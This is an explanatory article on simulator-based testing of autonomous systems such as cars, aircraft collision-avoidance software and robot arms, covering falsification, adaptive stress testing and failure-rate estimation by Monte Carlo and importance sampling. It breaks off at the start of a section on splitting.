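# Simulator-Based Failure Prediction and Policy Repair for Autonomous Systems

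## Policies, simulators and what counts as a failure

Simulator-based failure prediction is a way of testing an autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a drone or the software that runs a power grid, before it goes into service. Engineers run the system's control program in a computer model of its surroundings and search for conditions under which it fails. In policy repair, they then change the program so that it no longer fails under those conditions, while leaving the rest of its behaviour much as it was.

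### Why engineers look for failures in simulation

Testing the real machine instead of a simulator is slow and expensive, and some tests are dangerous. It is also a poor way to find rare events. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that developers often apply this kind of testing late, to mature systems whose failures can be extremely rare. If a machine fails once in ten thousand runs, finding one failure takes ten thousand real runs on average, and that failure may wreck the machine. Dawson and Fan (2023) restrict their search to simulation for this reason in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*.

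Most research on test environments for robots concerns simulation. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026) reviewed 247 papers on testing robots. Of the 59 that dealt mainly with the test environment, 43 concerned simulation and 13 concerned tests in the real world. Simulation is attractive partly for its low cost and partly because an engineer can run the same scenario again after every change to the software. But simulators reproduce friction, the bending of materials and sensor noise only roughly, which creates a difference between what happens in the simulator and what happens outside it, known as the sim-to-real gap.

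Simulated runs also take computing time. For one drone, *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) reports more than 24 seconds for a single full run that reached the faulty condition, compared with less than half a second for a reduced model that kept only the relevant behaviour. On one machine, ten thousand runs would take almost three days at 24 seconds each, but under an hour and a half at half a second each. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that many search methods assume simulated runs take little computing time.

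### Policy, environment and cost

A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. It is often a neural network, and is written π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable numbers, or parameters. This notation follows *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024).

The policy works in a closed loop. Its action changes the world, the changed world produces a new observation, and the policy responds to that. A simulator computes this loop one time step after another:

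o_t = R_φ(x_t)

x_{t+1} = f_φ(x_t, π_θ(o_t))

Here x_t is the state of the simulated world at time t, for example the positions and speeds of everything in it. The function R_φ produces the sensor readings for that state, such as a camera image, and f_φ computes the next state from the current one and the policy's action.

The symbol φ stands for the environment parameters, which are everything the simulator can vary that the designer does not control, such as friction, wind or the moves of other drivers. Dawson and colleagues put all randomness into φ, so gusts and sensor noise count as environment parameters too. Once θ and φ are fixed, the run always comes out the same way, so an engineer who has found a φ that causes a crash can reproduce it.

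The number of entries in φ depends on the problem. In Dawson and Fan's example of a system that keeps a fighter jet from flying into the ground, φ has five entries, all initial conditions of the flight. For a robot arm pushing an object, it has seven, covering the object's inertia and friction as well as measurement noise. For a formation of drones in an uncertain wind, it has 1,280. The user chooses which quantities to vary, and the analysis cannot identify a fixed quantity as the cause of a failure.

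The prior, p(φ), is the probability distribution that the engineer assumes for the environment parameters φ before any testing. It can come from historical data or reflect the system's intended operating limits. In Dawson and Fan's power-grid example, the prior gives each transmission line a 5% chance of failing. They rightly list the need to know this distribution among the main limitations of their method, since any error in the prior affects every probability the method produces.

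The cost J(θ, φ) measures how badly a run went, and the run counts as a failure when J(θ, φ) ≥ J*, where J* is the failure threshold. (The survey by Corso and colleagues reverses the sign, so that low numbers mean danger, but the two conventions are equivalent.) A yes-or-no result would be enough to define failure, but a graded score also lets a search procedure measure whether it is getting closer to one. For collision avoidance, the score is usually based on the closest distance between the two vehicles. An aviation requirement in the same survey forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

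Writing such requirements is harder than it looks. Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, call this work underappreciated and describe industrial requirements as ambiguous, sometimes inconsistent and very numerous. The difficulty matters because J and J* determine which failures the search can find. If the cost ignores passengers being thrown against their seat belts, a violent stop counts as a success.

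All the environment parameters for which a given policy fails make up its failure set:

F(θ) = {φ : J(θ, φ) ≥ J*}

The set of failures depends on the policy parameters θ. Changing the policy changes the set, so a repair can remove failures but can also introduce new ones.

Reliability engineers use "failure" a little differently, to mean the event of an item ceasing to perform a required function. They call the state of being unable to perform it a fault. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) follows this standard usage. A run with J ≥ J* need not contain a broken part, because failures can emerge from the interaction of subsystems that each work correctly, as the paper notes.

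### A car that brakes too late

A small example shows all of these pieces at once. A car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle is 25 m away the car's software orders full braking, and the brakes take hold after a delay of 0.3 s. The grip of the tyres on the road depends on a friction coefficient μ, where a higher value means more grip. The car's stopping distance in metres is

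15·0.3 + 15²/(2·9.81·μ)

The first term is the 4.5 m that the car covers before the brakes act. The second is the braking distance, which uses 9.81 m/s² for gravitational acceleration.

The policy is the rule "drive at 15 m/s and brake fully at 25 m", and θ consists of those two numbers, which the designer can change. The only environment parameter is friction, so φ = μ. Its prior is a normal distribution with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.05. The cost is the stopping distance minus the 25 m available, so the threshold is J* = 0.

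| Friction μ | Stopping distance | Cost J | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20.9 m | −4.1 m | stops in time |
| 0.60 | 23.6 m | −1.4 m | stops in time |
| 0.55 | 25.4 m | +0.4 m | hits at 1.9 m/s |
| 0.50 | 27.4 m | +2.4 m | hits at 4.9 m/s |

The cost reaches zero when the braking distance, 15²/(2·9.81·μ), equals the remaining 20.5 m. This happens at μ ≈ 0.56, and the failure set is every μ below that value. The boundary lies 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, so under a normal distribution μ falls below it with a probability of about 0.0025. The car therefore hits the obstacle in roughly one emergency stop out of 400, even though nothing in the car is broken.

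### Three different questions

Falsification is the search for at least one φ with J(θ, φ) ≥ J*, to find out whether any failure exists. Such a φ is called a counterexample. For the car, μ = 0.50 is a counterexample, although friction that low is very rare under the prior. Kapinski and colleagues stress that counterexamples are useful in practice because they give engineers specific cases to debug. But one counterexample can give a misleading picture of the other failures. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the other possibilities unexplored.

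*How often do failures occur?* The failure rate is the probability that a φ drawn from the prior lands in the failure set:

P_fail(θ) = E[1{J(θ, φ) ≥ J*}]

1{…} equals 1 when the run fails and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the prior. For the car, this gives a failure rate of 0.0025. Corso and colleagues regard the failure rate as the important number for certification, but it is also the number most sensitive to a bad prior. If the standard deviation of the friction were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the failure rate would be about 0.08, or about thirty times higher, even though the car, the physics and the failure set would be the same.

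*What kinds of failure are there?* The failure distribution answers this. It is the prior restricted to the failure set and rescaled so that it sums to one:

p(φ | failure) = p(φ)·1{J(θ, φ) ≥ J*} / P_fail(θ)

In the braking example, most failures occur at friction values just below the boundary. The average friction in a failed run is about 0.54, at which the car hits the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s, or jogging speed. Only about one failure in eighty happens at a friction under 0.50. An engineer who looked only for the worst case would not see that the typical crash in this model is so slow.

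With a single parameter, the failures form one interval and there is little to explore. There is more to explore in a power grid. The winter storms of February 2021 in Texas, which left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power, prompted Dawson and Fan's work, according to MIT News' *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission*. In their simulated grids, conventional searches identified one power line as the most vulnerable. Sampling a range of failures showed that losing this line together with a second one could black out the whole network.

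Surveys by Corso and colleagues, and later by Sitorus and colleagues, divide the field slightly differently. They list falsification and rate estimation, and add the search for the single most likely failure, which is the peak of the failure distribution (for the car, a μ just under 0.56). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that rate estimation can also accomplish the other two tasks, because its method finds failures while it builds up the distribution, and the most likely one can then be read off. That is a fair argument when somebody needs the rate anyway, but the additional runs add little when one counterexample is enough to send a policy back to its designers.

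### Testing and formal verification

Kapinski and colleagues distinguish testing, which checks a finite list of cases, from formal verification, which proves a claim about every case of a mathematical model. They add that a continuously varying parameter has infinitely many values, so testing always leaves almost all of them untried.

Suppose an engineer tests the braking car at μ = 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and it stops every time. If the engineer then runs a hundred simulated stops with friction drawn from the prior, the chance of seeing no collision is about 78%, so the faulty policy will probably pass. A one-line algebraic proof, by contrast, can cover infinitely many values of μ. The cost J falls steadily as μ rises and equals zero at μ ≈ 0.56, so the car stops for every higher value.

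It worked because the whole system fits in one formula, which is not true of a car that steers by camera and neural network. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that small neural networks permit formal proofs based on their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Kapinski and colleagues found no mature proof tools that could handle detailed industrial models of systems such as engines. These limits make black-box methods appealing, because they feed inputs to a system and observe the outputs without using any knowledge of how it works inside. Sometimes commercial secrecy leaves no other choice. The ship models that Sitorus and colleagues discuss, for example, can combine subsystems from different suppliers, who deliver them as compiled code to hide how they work.

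Proving a system safe means showing that no counterexample exists. Falsification searches for a counterexample, and finding one refutes the safety claim, at least for the simulated system. Failing to find one does not by itself prove the system safe, although confidence can reasonably grow as the search covers more cases.

Proofs have a weakness too, because they apply only to the model. If the real brakes took 0.5 s to engage, the car would travel 7.5 m before slowing down and would hit the obstacle at μ = 0.60, even though the algebra above would still be correct.

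### From flight software to learned policies

Engineers were automating the search for failures well before neural networks controlled anything important. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) tested the control software of autonomous vehicles by injecting combinations of faults in a vehicle simulator. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising candidates and recombines them over many generations, to pick the combinations most likely to cause noteworthy behaviour. The US Navy was also concerned about testing the Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems meant to help pilots in combat. Davies, McMaster and Stark wrote in *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation* that no rigorous methods then existed for testing such airborne software.

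Car makers came to the problem because their cars contained so much code. According to Kapinski and colleagues, the software of a premium car could run to 100 million lines by 2016, and engineers still often chose simulation conditions by intuition. Methods for selecting them automatically were only emerging.

Learned policies made intuition even less reliable, because nobody writes their rules down. In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018), Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues stated safety requirements in formal logic and searched simulations for violations by complex robot controllers produced by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In 2023, Dawson and Fan added repair, with a procedure that alternates between predicting failures and changing the design. The subject now has a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer,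 Katz and colleagues, which covers falsification and rate estimation before formal methods.

In the 2026 study by Sitorus and colleagues, the tester is a learned policy. It steers several simulated ships at once to cause a collision with a vessel that has a collision-avoidance system. The researchers report that they can also make the tester effective against another version of that system.

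## Searching a simulator for failures

### Turning a requirement into a score

For simple requirements, engineers choose the cost J by hand. For more complicated ones, they often write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals change over time, and compute J from the formula. Corso and colleagues describe a widely used version called signal temporal logic. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, as in "the distance is at least 2 m", and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" specify when the statement must hold.

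The robustness of a run, written ρ, is the margin by which the run satisfies the formula. A negative value means that the run violates it. For "always keep at least 2 m of distance", the calculation takes the margin at every time step and keeps the smallest one:

ρ = min over t of (d_t − 2)

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d_t | 6.0 m | 4.1 m | 2.7 m | 2.3 m | 3.5 m |
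| Margin d_t − 2 | 4.0 m | 2.1 m | 0.7 m | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |

The robustness here is 0.3 m, so the run meets the requirement by that margin. If a gust reduced the fourth distance to 1.6 m, the robustness would be −0.4 m and the run would be a counterexample. Setting J = −ρ and J* = 0 turns robustness into the cost used so far, with a run whose smallest distance is exactly 2 m counted as a failure. "Always" takes the minimum over time because a single violation breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the maximum because meeting the condition once is enough.

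Robustness can be hard to minimise. In the table, small changes to any distance except the fourth leave ρ unchanged, so they give the search no guidance. Combining quantities with different ranges can also hide changes in one of them. In the aviation rule of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the margin at each moment is the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100, where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations. At 3,000 feet horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the margin is 2,500, and a small change in altitude does not affect it. Rescaling the variables helps, but Corso and colleagues point out that this requires their ranges, which engineers may not know in advance.

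### Random sampling, optimisers and gradients

Random sampling draws environment parameters from the prior, runs the simulator and checks the result. The car that brakes too late fails in about one emergency stop out of 400, so finding a collision takes about 400 runs on average. Random sampling doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, but it finds failures in the proportions that the prior implies, so an engineer can estimate how often each kind occurs by counting them.

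A black-box optimiser uses the scores of earlier runs to choose the next one. For the braking car, it might start at a friction of 0.70, where the car stops 4.1 m short of the obstacle, and then try 0.65 (2.9 m short), 0.60 (1.4 m short) and 0.55, where the car hits the obstacle. This search takes four runs instead of 400, but it is among the easiest cases because the score depends on only one parameter and changes steadily with it.

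Most simulated systems also have dead ends, where no failure has occurred but every small change in the conditions makes the run safer. Simulated annealing can escape them. It changes the conditions at random and keeps any change that lowers the robustness, but it also accepts a change that raises the robustness by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ). With β = 2, it accepts a rise of 0.5 about 37% of the time and a rise of 2 about 2% of the time. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model to the robustness scores so far and uses it to pick the next run. This suits slow simulators, but the usual models work poorly with many parameters or many runs.

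S-TaLiRo, an early tool of this kind, dates from 2011. Aerts, Tong Minh and colleagues (2018) describe it as a Matlab toolbox whose name stands for "Systems Temporal Logic Robustness". It minimises robustness with general-purpose optimisers such as simulated annealing, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018). Such a tool is easy to connect to a simulator because it needs only a score for each run. But it treats a whole sequence of disturbances as one point in a very large space. If the wind can take ten values at each of 50 time steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences.

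If the simulator is differentiable, a search can follow the slope of the cost directly. A differentiable simulator calculates, along with the outcome of a run, how much the cost would change with each environment parameter. It does so with the chain rule, by multiplying the sensitivities of successive time steps. For the braking car the slope is

dJ/dμ = −15²/(2·9.81·μ²)

At μ = 0.70 the slope is −23.4 m per unit of friction. The cost function is −4.1 m there, so lowering the friction by 4.1/23.4 ≈ 0.18, to about 0.52, should bring it to zero. The second run uses that value and ends in a collision. Gradients save more runs as the number of parameters grows. In the drone formation with 1,280 wind parameters, an engineer without gradients would need 1,280 extra runs to estimate the slope, nudging one parameter in each.

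Computing gradients requires access to the internals of the simulator and the policy, so it isn't possible for subsystems supplied only as compiled code. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes to a run, so a search that follows them can get stuck like any other local search. They can also change abruptly, for instance when two objects touch or when the smallest margin moves from one time step to another. Corso and colleagues mention smooth approximations of robustness that make the changes between time steps less abrupt.

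### Adaptive stress testing

A search that only minimises robustness may return failures that nobody could prevent. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. The Toyota Research Institute of North America similarly argues in its slides that "never crash" is too simple a requirement and that engineers have to spell out the exceptions. Adaptive stress testing instead addresses the problem by looking for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

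The method treats the search as a game in which a reinforcement-learning agent plays against the system under test:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed initial state.
2. At each time step the agent picks a disturbance x_t, such as a gust or a pilot's turn.
3. The simulator advances by one step, including the response of the system under test, and reports how probable the disturbance was.
4. The agent receives the logarithm of that probability, log p(x_t | s_t), as its reward for the step, where s_t is the current state.
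5. When the run ends in a failure, the agent receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is how far the run stayed from failing.
6. The agent adjusts its choices and the next run begins.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run has the highest total reward. Suppose one failing sequence has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and another has 0.2 at each of three steps. Their products are 0.0025 and 0.008, and their rewards before the bonus are −6.0 and −4.8. The agent therefore learns to prefer the second sequence, which has no very unlikely step.

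Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The researchers had only compiled code and could not see its internal state, so their agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. This made every run repeatable without access to that state.

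They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each. A statistical model built from radar data supplied the starting positions and the pilots' normal behaviour. The simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and the sensors had no noise. In 18 encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, as defined by the 500-foot and 100-foot limits.

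That 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were chosen to be risky and the agent was trying to make the encounters more dangerous. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, which Lee and colleagues also cite, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.00017. The search was useful because it showed how near-collisions can happen. In several encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot reacted to the first instruction, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first flew opposite to the instruction, which real pilots do not normally do. The researchers reported their results to the development team.

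These cases also show that a counterexample proves little by itself. The requirement failed in a closed loop of collision avoidance software, simulated pilots and simulated aircraft, and the five-second delay was an assumption about the pilots. Engineers still have to work out whether the fault lies in the software, the delay or the model of pilot behaviour.

Lee and colleagues also built a version that runs two systems side by side and rewards the agent when one fails and the other does not. This version can search an updated system for weaknesses that its predecessor did not have.

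### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

Reinforcement learning needs many runs, and detailed simulators are slow. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first found failures in a faster, less detailed simulator and then adapted them to a slow, detailed one. Their test case was a car approaching a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s while a pedestrian crossed.

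The adaptation starts ten steps before the end of the failing run, where little time remains for events to unfold differently. The agent trains from there in the high-fidelity simulator until it produces a collision. The starting point then moves back four steps and training continues, and this repeats until the agent can cause a collision from the beginning. Because the agent may depart from the original sequence, it can find a failure that resembles the one from the low-fidelity simulator without being identical. After five consecutive moves back without a collision, the procedure discards the candidate as an artifact of the low-fidelity simulator.

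Koren and colleagues built four pairs of simulators, with one difference between the two simulators in each pair, and counted the steps each method needed in the simulator that took more compute. The agent either started from scratch in that simulator or, where the two simulators allowed it, kept what it had learned in the other.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Costly steps, direct search | Costly steps, agent from scratch | Costly steps, agent kept | Cheap steps |
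|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No tracking filter for the pedestrian | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| No simulated laser sensor | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The method needed between 4.7% and 44.1% as many slow simulator steps as a direct search, but it also needed fast steps, which can cancel the time saved. Without the tracking filter, for example, it used 112,000 fast steps to avoid about 42,000 slow ones, so it saves computing time only if a fast step takes less than about 38% as long as a slow one. The paper also reports a single number for each setting and does not indicate how much it would vary if the search were repeated. Keeping the trained agent was faster in all three cases where it was possible, but the researchers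 saw other cases in which the trained agent found no failures and an agent starting from scratch did.

The next experiment used DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator by Nvidia. After 265,450 steps in low-fidelity simulation, the method found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours. A direct search in the simpler setting took 44,800 steps, which would take more than four days at DriveSim's pace, but nobody ran a direct search in DriveSim for comparison. The experiment shows that the method runs on an industrial simulator, but it gives little evidence about the failures of a real driving system because the driver was still a simple rule-based model.

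Candidates that fail only in the low-fidelity simulator are false alarms relative to the high-fidelity one. Replaying failures in the high-fidelity simulator can expose these false alarms, but it cannot reveal failures that the low-fidelity search missed. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some high-fidelity failures may have no close low-fidelity counterpart, and that starting from low-fidelity failures can make these harder to find. They accept this bias because they aim to find a likely and instructive failure, but they say it could be a critical flaw when estimating the failure rate.

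### Why searches return the same failure, and how to find others

An optimiser is designed to find the best-scoring result, so it may leave other failures unreported. Lee and colleagues explain that once adaptive stress testing has found a failure, all further effort goes into finding a more likely version of it. Local searches have a related problem. If a wide slope in the score leads to one group of failures, most starting points will lead there, and repeated searches will mostly find the same group.

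One remedy, described by Corso and colleagues, is to add a term to the cost function that rewards the search for exploring new areas. They also cover rapidly exploring random trees, a family of methods that pick a random state of the simulated world, find the closest state that an earlier run has reached and look for a disturbance that moves the system from there towards the random state. The runs spread out as branches of a tree, and one variant adds a new branch only if it differs enough from the existing ones. Importance sampling and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which are methods for estimating failure rates, can also produce varied failures.

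Another approach is to map the border between success and failure. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) does this for a Franka Panda robot arm that picks up and places objects in Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator. The arm followed a hand-written program. The study varied eight parameters, including friction (0.05 to 1.2), the object's mass (0.05 to 2 kg) and size, errors in the joint positions and the number of obstacles.

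Kim first spread 10,000 runs evenly over the whole range with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each continuous parameter into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of these runs. Kim then divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and kept the part where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. The second stage consisted of another 10,000 runs inside these narrower ranges, with 30% of them reserved for heavy, slippery objects. Both stages and a further 10,000 runs on a different arm took less than 14 hours in total on one graphics card.

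Across both stages, 38.1% of the arm's failures were timeouts, 26.6% were dropped objects, 20.4% were collisions and 14.9% were missed grasps. At low friction, the most common failure was usually a timeout because the gripper kept slipping, while above a friction of about 0.77 it was a collision. A repair based on a single counterexample would have addressed only one of these kinds of failure.

It is less clear whether the second stage improved the map. Kim fitted a statistical model to predict failure from the parameters and measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. The AUC rose from 0.754 after the first stage to 0.780 with both stages, but the second model was fitted to twice as many runs. Kim also compares it with 20,000 evenly spread runs, again reporting 0.754, but the paper's list of experiments contains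 no such set for this arm. By Kim's own measure, the second stage covered 31.1% of the border zone, while sampling evenly within the narrowed ranges should have covered about 40%.

The paper also gives a formula for the friction μ* at which an object of mass m (in kilograms) has a 50% chance of success:

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m)

For 0.1 kg the formula gives 0.43, as Kim states. For 1 kg it gives 0.82, but the value in the text is 0.62. An operator should not set limits from this formula until someone has resolved the discrepancy and checked the border on a real arm. Kim plans to do that check with 500 trials.

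Kim also tested seven vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The boundary search did not apply to them. They ran on 68 fixed scenarios and failed every one, including the 20 easiest, while the hand-written program passed them all. One of the seven, a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of runs on a standard benchmark in a different simulator.

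Kim attributes the collapse to differences between the two simulators, such as rendering and contact physics, and argues that the hand-written program's success rules out a fault in the test setup. That argument is weak because the learned models depended on captured camera images and on a conversion of their outputs into joint movements, and the hand-written program presumably needed neither. For one model, Kim suspects a mismatch in the scale of the movements, which would be an error in this conversion. The 476 failed runs therefore show that the combination of model, connection and simulator does not work, but not which part is at fault.

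Other recent tests of learned robot policies stay inside one simulator and deliberately vary a few things. According to Kim's summary, *LIBERO-PRO* (October 2025) found that models' success rates fell from above 90% to almost zero when testers moved objects, reworded instructions or changed the starting state. *LIBERO-Plus*, from the same month, extended this to seven kinds of variation with 21 subtypes. Such tests show which kind of change breaks a policy, and they may well expose a policy that has memorised its training scenes.

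*FailSafe* (2025) uses a more limited method, disturbing a simulated arm during a task by shifting, rotating or temporarily freezing it. Whenever the task then fails, it records the images and movements, which provides plenty of labelled examples for learning recovery. The method cannot reveal a kind of failure that the designers did not list.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

In 82 of the 100 aircraft encounters, the search ended without finding a near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these encounters contained no such failure or the algorithm missed it. When a search finds no failure, the strength of the evidence that none exists depends on which scenarios it tried.

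With random sampling, the number of runs without a failure puts a limit on the likely failure rate. If the braking car failed in 0.25% of stops or more, the chance of 1,200 independent runs without a collision would be below 5%. An engineer who sees 1,200 clean runs can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate under the assumed prior is below 0.25%. The same calculation does not work for an optimiser, because its runs depend on one another and a million of them may be stuck in the same region, providing very little information about the rest of the space.

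Coverage measures describe how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible conditions. Dang (2018) presents coverage as a way to quantify the "correctness degree" of a system when testing finds no bug. One such measure is dispersion, the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest test. The five tests of the braking car at frictions from 0.60 to 0.80 all ended safely. But if the engineer cares about every value from 0.40 to 0.80, their dispersion is 0.20, because 0.40 is that far from the nearest test. The failures in this range all occur between 0.40 and about 0.56, where no test was run. Four more tests at 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 would reduce the dispersion to 0.025 and find the collisions.

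The number of runs needed for good coverage grows quickly with the number of parameters. Testing ten values of each of eight parameters in every combination takes 100 million runs. Ten thousand runs, the number in each stage on Kim's Franka arm, would cover about three values per parameter. For long runs, measuring coverage over the states that a system passes through can take less computation, but Corso and colleagues note that many states may be impossible to reach, so coverage may never come close to 100%. They describe stopping when more runs no longer increase coverage. This is sensible when computation is limited, although coverage can also stall because the search is bad at reaching new states.

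Even with dense coverage, a narrow failure region can fit between tests. Ruling this out requires a limit on how fast the cost function can change. For example, at a friction of 0.60 the car stops 1.4 m before the obstacle. Between 0.57 and 0.60 the stopping distance changes by at most 36 m per unit of friction, so it can grow by no more than 1.1 m over that interval, and this one test proves the whole interval safe. The limit of 36 comes from the braking formula. A black-box simulator provides no such limit, and without one, a search that finds no failures tells us only about the conditions it tested.

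## Estimating how often failures occur

### Counting failures

Random sampling, also called plain Monte Carlo sampling, gives the simplest estimate of a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, N. If all N runs succeed, the estimate is zero, but the true rate, P_fail, may be higher. The chance of N successes in a row is (1 − P_fail)^N, which drops below 5% once P_fail exceeds about 3/N. An engineer who has seen no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N. The 0.25% limit for the braking car's 1,200 clean stops came from this rule. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean runs.

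When failures do turn up, the precision depends on how many there are. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

√((1 − P_fail)/(N·P_fail)) ≈ 1/√(N·P_fail)

and N·P_fail is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% takes about 100 failures, so a rate of one in a million takes 10⁸ runs. The braking car, with its rate of 0.0025, would need about 40,500.

Measuring the failure rate in a real test problem can take a very large number of runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the four-legged robot Go2, which means an average of 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred. Fifty trials on a real robot with the same failure rate would show no failures 98% of the time. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical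 Autonomous Systems* (2024), Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues ran two billion simulated lunar landings to measure a failure rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Those landings would take 520 days on a single processor core.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the environment parameters from a different distribution, the proposal q(φ), under which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by q(φ) inside the definition of the failure rate:

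P_fail = ∫ 1{J ≥ J*}·p(φ) dφ = ∫ 1{J ≥ J*}·[p(φ)/q(φ)]·q(φ) dφ

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. So the engineer draws φ₁, …, φ_N from the proposal, runs the simulator on each and computes

estimate = (1/N)·Σ 1{J(θ, φᵢ) ≥ J*}·w(φᵢ), with w(φ) = p(φ)/q(φ)

The weight w is small for samples that the proposal draws more often than the prior would. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failure possible under the prior.

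For the braking car, the engineer can draw friction from a normal distribution with mean 0.56 instead of 0.70 and leave the standard deviation at 0.05. About half of the draws then end in a collision. Dividing the two normal densities gives

w(μ) = exp(56·(μ − 0.63))

At μ = 0.55 the weight is about 0.011, because friction near 0.55 is 88 times rarer under the prior than under the proposal. Suppose five draws come out like this:

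| Friction drawn | Outcome | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | hits | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.53 | hits | 0.0037 | 0.0037 |
| 0.55 | hits | 0.0113 | 0.0113 |
| 0.59 | stops | 0.1065 | 0 |
| 0.63 | stops | 1.0000 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.0157, and dividing by five gives an estimate of 0.0031. The true value is 0.0025. Getting this close with five draws was lucky, since the standard error is about 80%. Reducing it to 10% takes 320 draws, compared with 40,500 for plain sampling.

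The best proposal is the failure distribution itself. Every draw from it fails and has a weight equal to the failure rate, P_fail, so a single run would give the exact answer. But calculating that weight requires knowing P_fail, which is what the engineer is trying to estimate. Practical methods therefore use a proposal that resembles the failure distribution and has a computable density.

### Why the weights break down

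With many environment parameters, the weight is a product of many factors, so small mismatches multiply. Suppose a system has 100 independent parameters that are unrelated to the failure, and the proposal is off by half a standard deviation in each. A typical factor is then about 0.88, and the product of 100 such factors is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. The average weight is still exactly 1, because a few extremely rare draws have enormous weights. A sample of ordinary size will contain none of these draws, so the estimate usually comes out far too low. The scatter of the results is little help in detecting this error, because it is calculated from the same sample.

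Long runs have the same problem, since every time step with its own disturbance adds a factor to the importance weight. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) of NASA trained an adversary by adaptive stress testing and built the proposal around its disturbances. To limit the weights, they drew from the original prior with a probability of 5% at each step, so no single factor can exceed 20. But the limit over ten steps is 20¹⁰, about 10¹³, so this offers less protection than it seems to.

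The test case was an aircraft that drifts in gusts while landing and does nothing to correct its course. It is simple enough that its failure rate can be calculated exactly, at 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and ten million further runs, the estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. This is impressively close, since plain sampling would need more than 10¹² runs to produce one failure. Still, the standard error is large, and the paper reports that an adversary with too little training consistently makes the estimate too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety case because it makes the system look safer than it is.

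### Splitting and Markov chains

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a chain of less rare events. It sets intermediate levels J₁ < J₂ < … < J* of the cost and multiplies the probabilities of getting from one to the next:

P_fail = P(J ≥ J₁) · P(J ≥ J₂ | J ≥ J₁) · … · P(J ≥ J* | J ≥ J_k)

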